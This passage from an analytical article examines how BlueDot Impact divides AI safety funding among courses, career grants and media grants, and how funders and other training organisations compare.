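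Another recipient, Bryce Cai, estimated that his move into AI safety would have taken several months longer without a grant. If a typical $63,000 grant brings someone into the field six months sooner, BlueDot pays about $126,000 for each extra year of work, roughly what it might cost to employ someone for that year. A grant is much better value if the recipient would never have moved without it. Coefficient Giving says it prefers applicants who couldn't find the money elsewhere, which should make such cases more likely.

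### Whether the courses are now a way to find people to back

One explanation for the change is that BlueDot now uses its courses mainly to find a few people worth supporting. The plan to choose incubator participants from AGI Strategy and the early rules for rapid grants both fit this explanation. So does Li-Lian Ang's April post, in which she asked why anyone should apply for AGI Strategy when the material is free online. She answered that applicants were really applying for access to a community of more than 8,000 people, with grants and individual advice to support them.

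BlueDot's advice to newcomers is consistent with its spending. In November 2026 Ang published *Don't just get a job, solve the problem* on BlueDot's blog, for readers who already believe that AI safety is among the most important things they could work on. The post advises them to choose a problem rather than an open job. Someone who does so may have no employer for a while, and a grant can pay their rent until they find one.

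But BlueDot's spending is hard to explain if finding such people is the courses' only purpose. BlueDot has made 114 career, media and seed grants, and it has more than 10,000 alumni. Even if each grant went to a different graduate, BlueDot would have taught about 90 people for each one it backed heavily. Teaching those 90 would have cost around $60,000, about as much as the average career grant. The courses make more sense if BlueDot also values the graduates who find jobs without its money.

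Many grant recipients may never have taken a course, either. BlueDot Impact now tells people to apply for a rapid grant if they are unsure whether they qualify, and Coefficient Giving sends BlueDot everyone who would have applied to its own old programme. BlueDot could settle the question by publishing the share of grantees who had taken a course before receiving a grant.

### Whether BlueDot pays others to educate the public

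BlueDot may value general education but have decided that journalists and video makers do it better. It says its media grants are for people "helping more people understand AI and biological risks", an educational aim that does not depend on the audience changing careers.

The grants to creators could also be a sensible use of money. If a creator with an average grant reached 100,000 people, the grant would cost 73 cents per person. By comparison, the Future of AI course has had 3,245 graduates. But watching a video involves much less than finishing a course, and BlueDot has not published how many people its grantees reached or what those people learned.

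Media is also the smallest of the four programmes, at about 7% of the total. Manifund didn't mention it on 1 November, so it may be very new and its share could grow. So far, BlueDot has spent more than six times as much on helping people move into the field as on helping journalists and creators explain it.

When Erwan offered to mentor fellows at MATS, his list of suggested projects included a series of workshops for policymakers about AI risks and what governments could do. This suggests that he was willing to support teaching policymakers, but as a fellow's project rather than a regular BlueDot course. He also suggested persuading a "high-value" group to commit fully to AI safety, such as elite military units, winners of mathematics olympiads or product managers at fast-growing startups.

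### Whether the funders shaped the choice

One funder supplied about 95% of the money BlueDot had raised by late 2025. This funder pays for work on catastrophic risks, and BlueDot had good reason to please it. A course that helped civil servants understand AI before they returned to their usual jobs would be harder to defend to it than one that produced researchers.

The timing is a problem for this explanation, though. Open Philanthropy's stated purpose hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, while BlueDot first widened its courses and then concentrated on people ready to change jobs. BlueDot also used Open Philanthropy's money for the pandemic pilot and the economics course. Most of the money was general support, which BlueDot could spend as it chose. BlueDot had also been writing about career changes since it was founded.

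Coefficient Giving's rules aren't narrow either. Its call for projects, listed as *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, supports initiatives that help society deal with advanced AI. Manifund reports that the call covers media, events and groups as well as training. Someone who wanted to teach officials could at least apply.

The funder's influence is clearest in the career programme, where it handed over both the work and some of the money. But BlueDot already wanted to do something similar. Before its present grants existed, it planned a scheme, described in BlueDot Impact's *The Bridge*, of selective grants for people with a strong record who were ready to leave their careers. BlueDot wrote that the field's biggest bottleneck was "getting the right people to go all-in", not ideas or funding. The funder and BlueDot probably wanted much the same thing, and the money let BlueDot do it on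 a larger scale.

### Other funders and training organisations

BlueDot's budget is evidence only of its own priorities. Manifund expects the main AI safety funders to give away about $1.85 billion in 2026, a figure that counts some money twice, and BlueDot's share is around 0.6%. Other funders have quite different priorities. Schmidt Sciences mainly funds academic research, and Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, is interested in liability laws and ways to switch AI systems off.

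Interest in helping people into new careers extends well beyond AI safety. In 2026, Coefficient Giving invited applications from organisations that move people into work with high social impact, including global health and farm animal welfare. It received 474 applications and committed about $13 million, though it had expected to spend about $5 million.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, is a better example than BlueDot of a funder paying for public education. By November 2026 it had paused its PhD fellowship, and its only open programme paid people who make videos and other media about AI safety. It had also given $1 million to the production company HITRECORD.

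Most training organisations still aim at future researchers. In May 2024, Open Philanthropy gave about $2.4 million to support MATS (Open Philanthropy, 2024). The Center for AI Safety builds infrastructure for researchers and makes educational resources to encourage newcomers to join the field, according to its *Field Building Projects*.

ML4Good has moved in the opposite direction from BlueDot. In January 2025, Open Philanthropy gave it about $140,000 to teach machine learning and alignment to people early in their careers (*ML4Good — AI Safety Bootcamps*, 2025). By September 2026 it was also teaching senior lawyers and risk managers, as Hernandez described.

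Local groups may do more general teaching than any of them. AI Safety Montréal runs a version of AGI Strategy for 10 to 12 people, in English or French. It welcomes anyone who has followed the debate about AI risk from a distance, and tells people who aren't sure the course is for them to apply anyway. The group uses BlueDot's curriculum, which costs BlueDot almost nothing to share, so this teaching wouldn't show up in BlueDot's spending.
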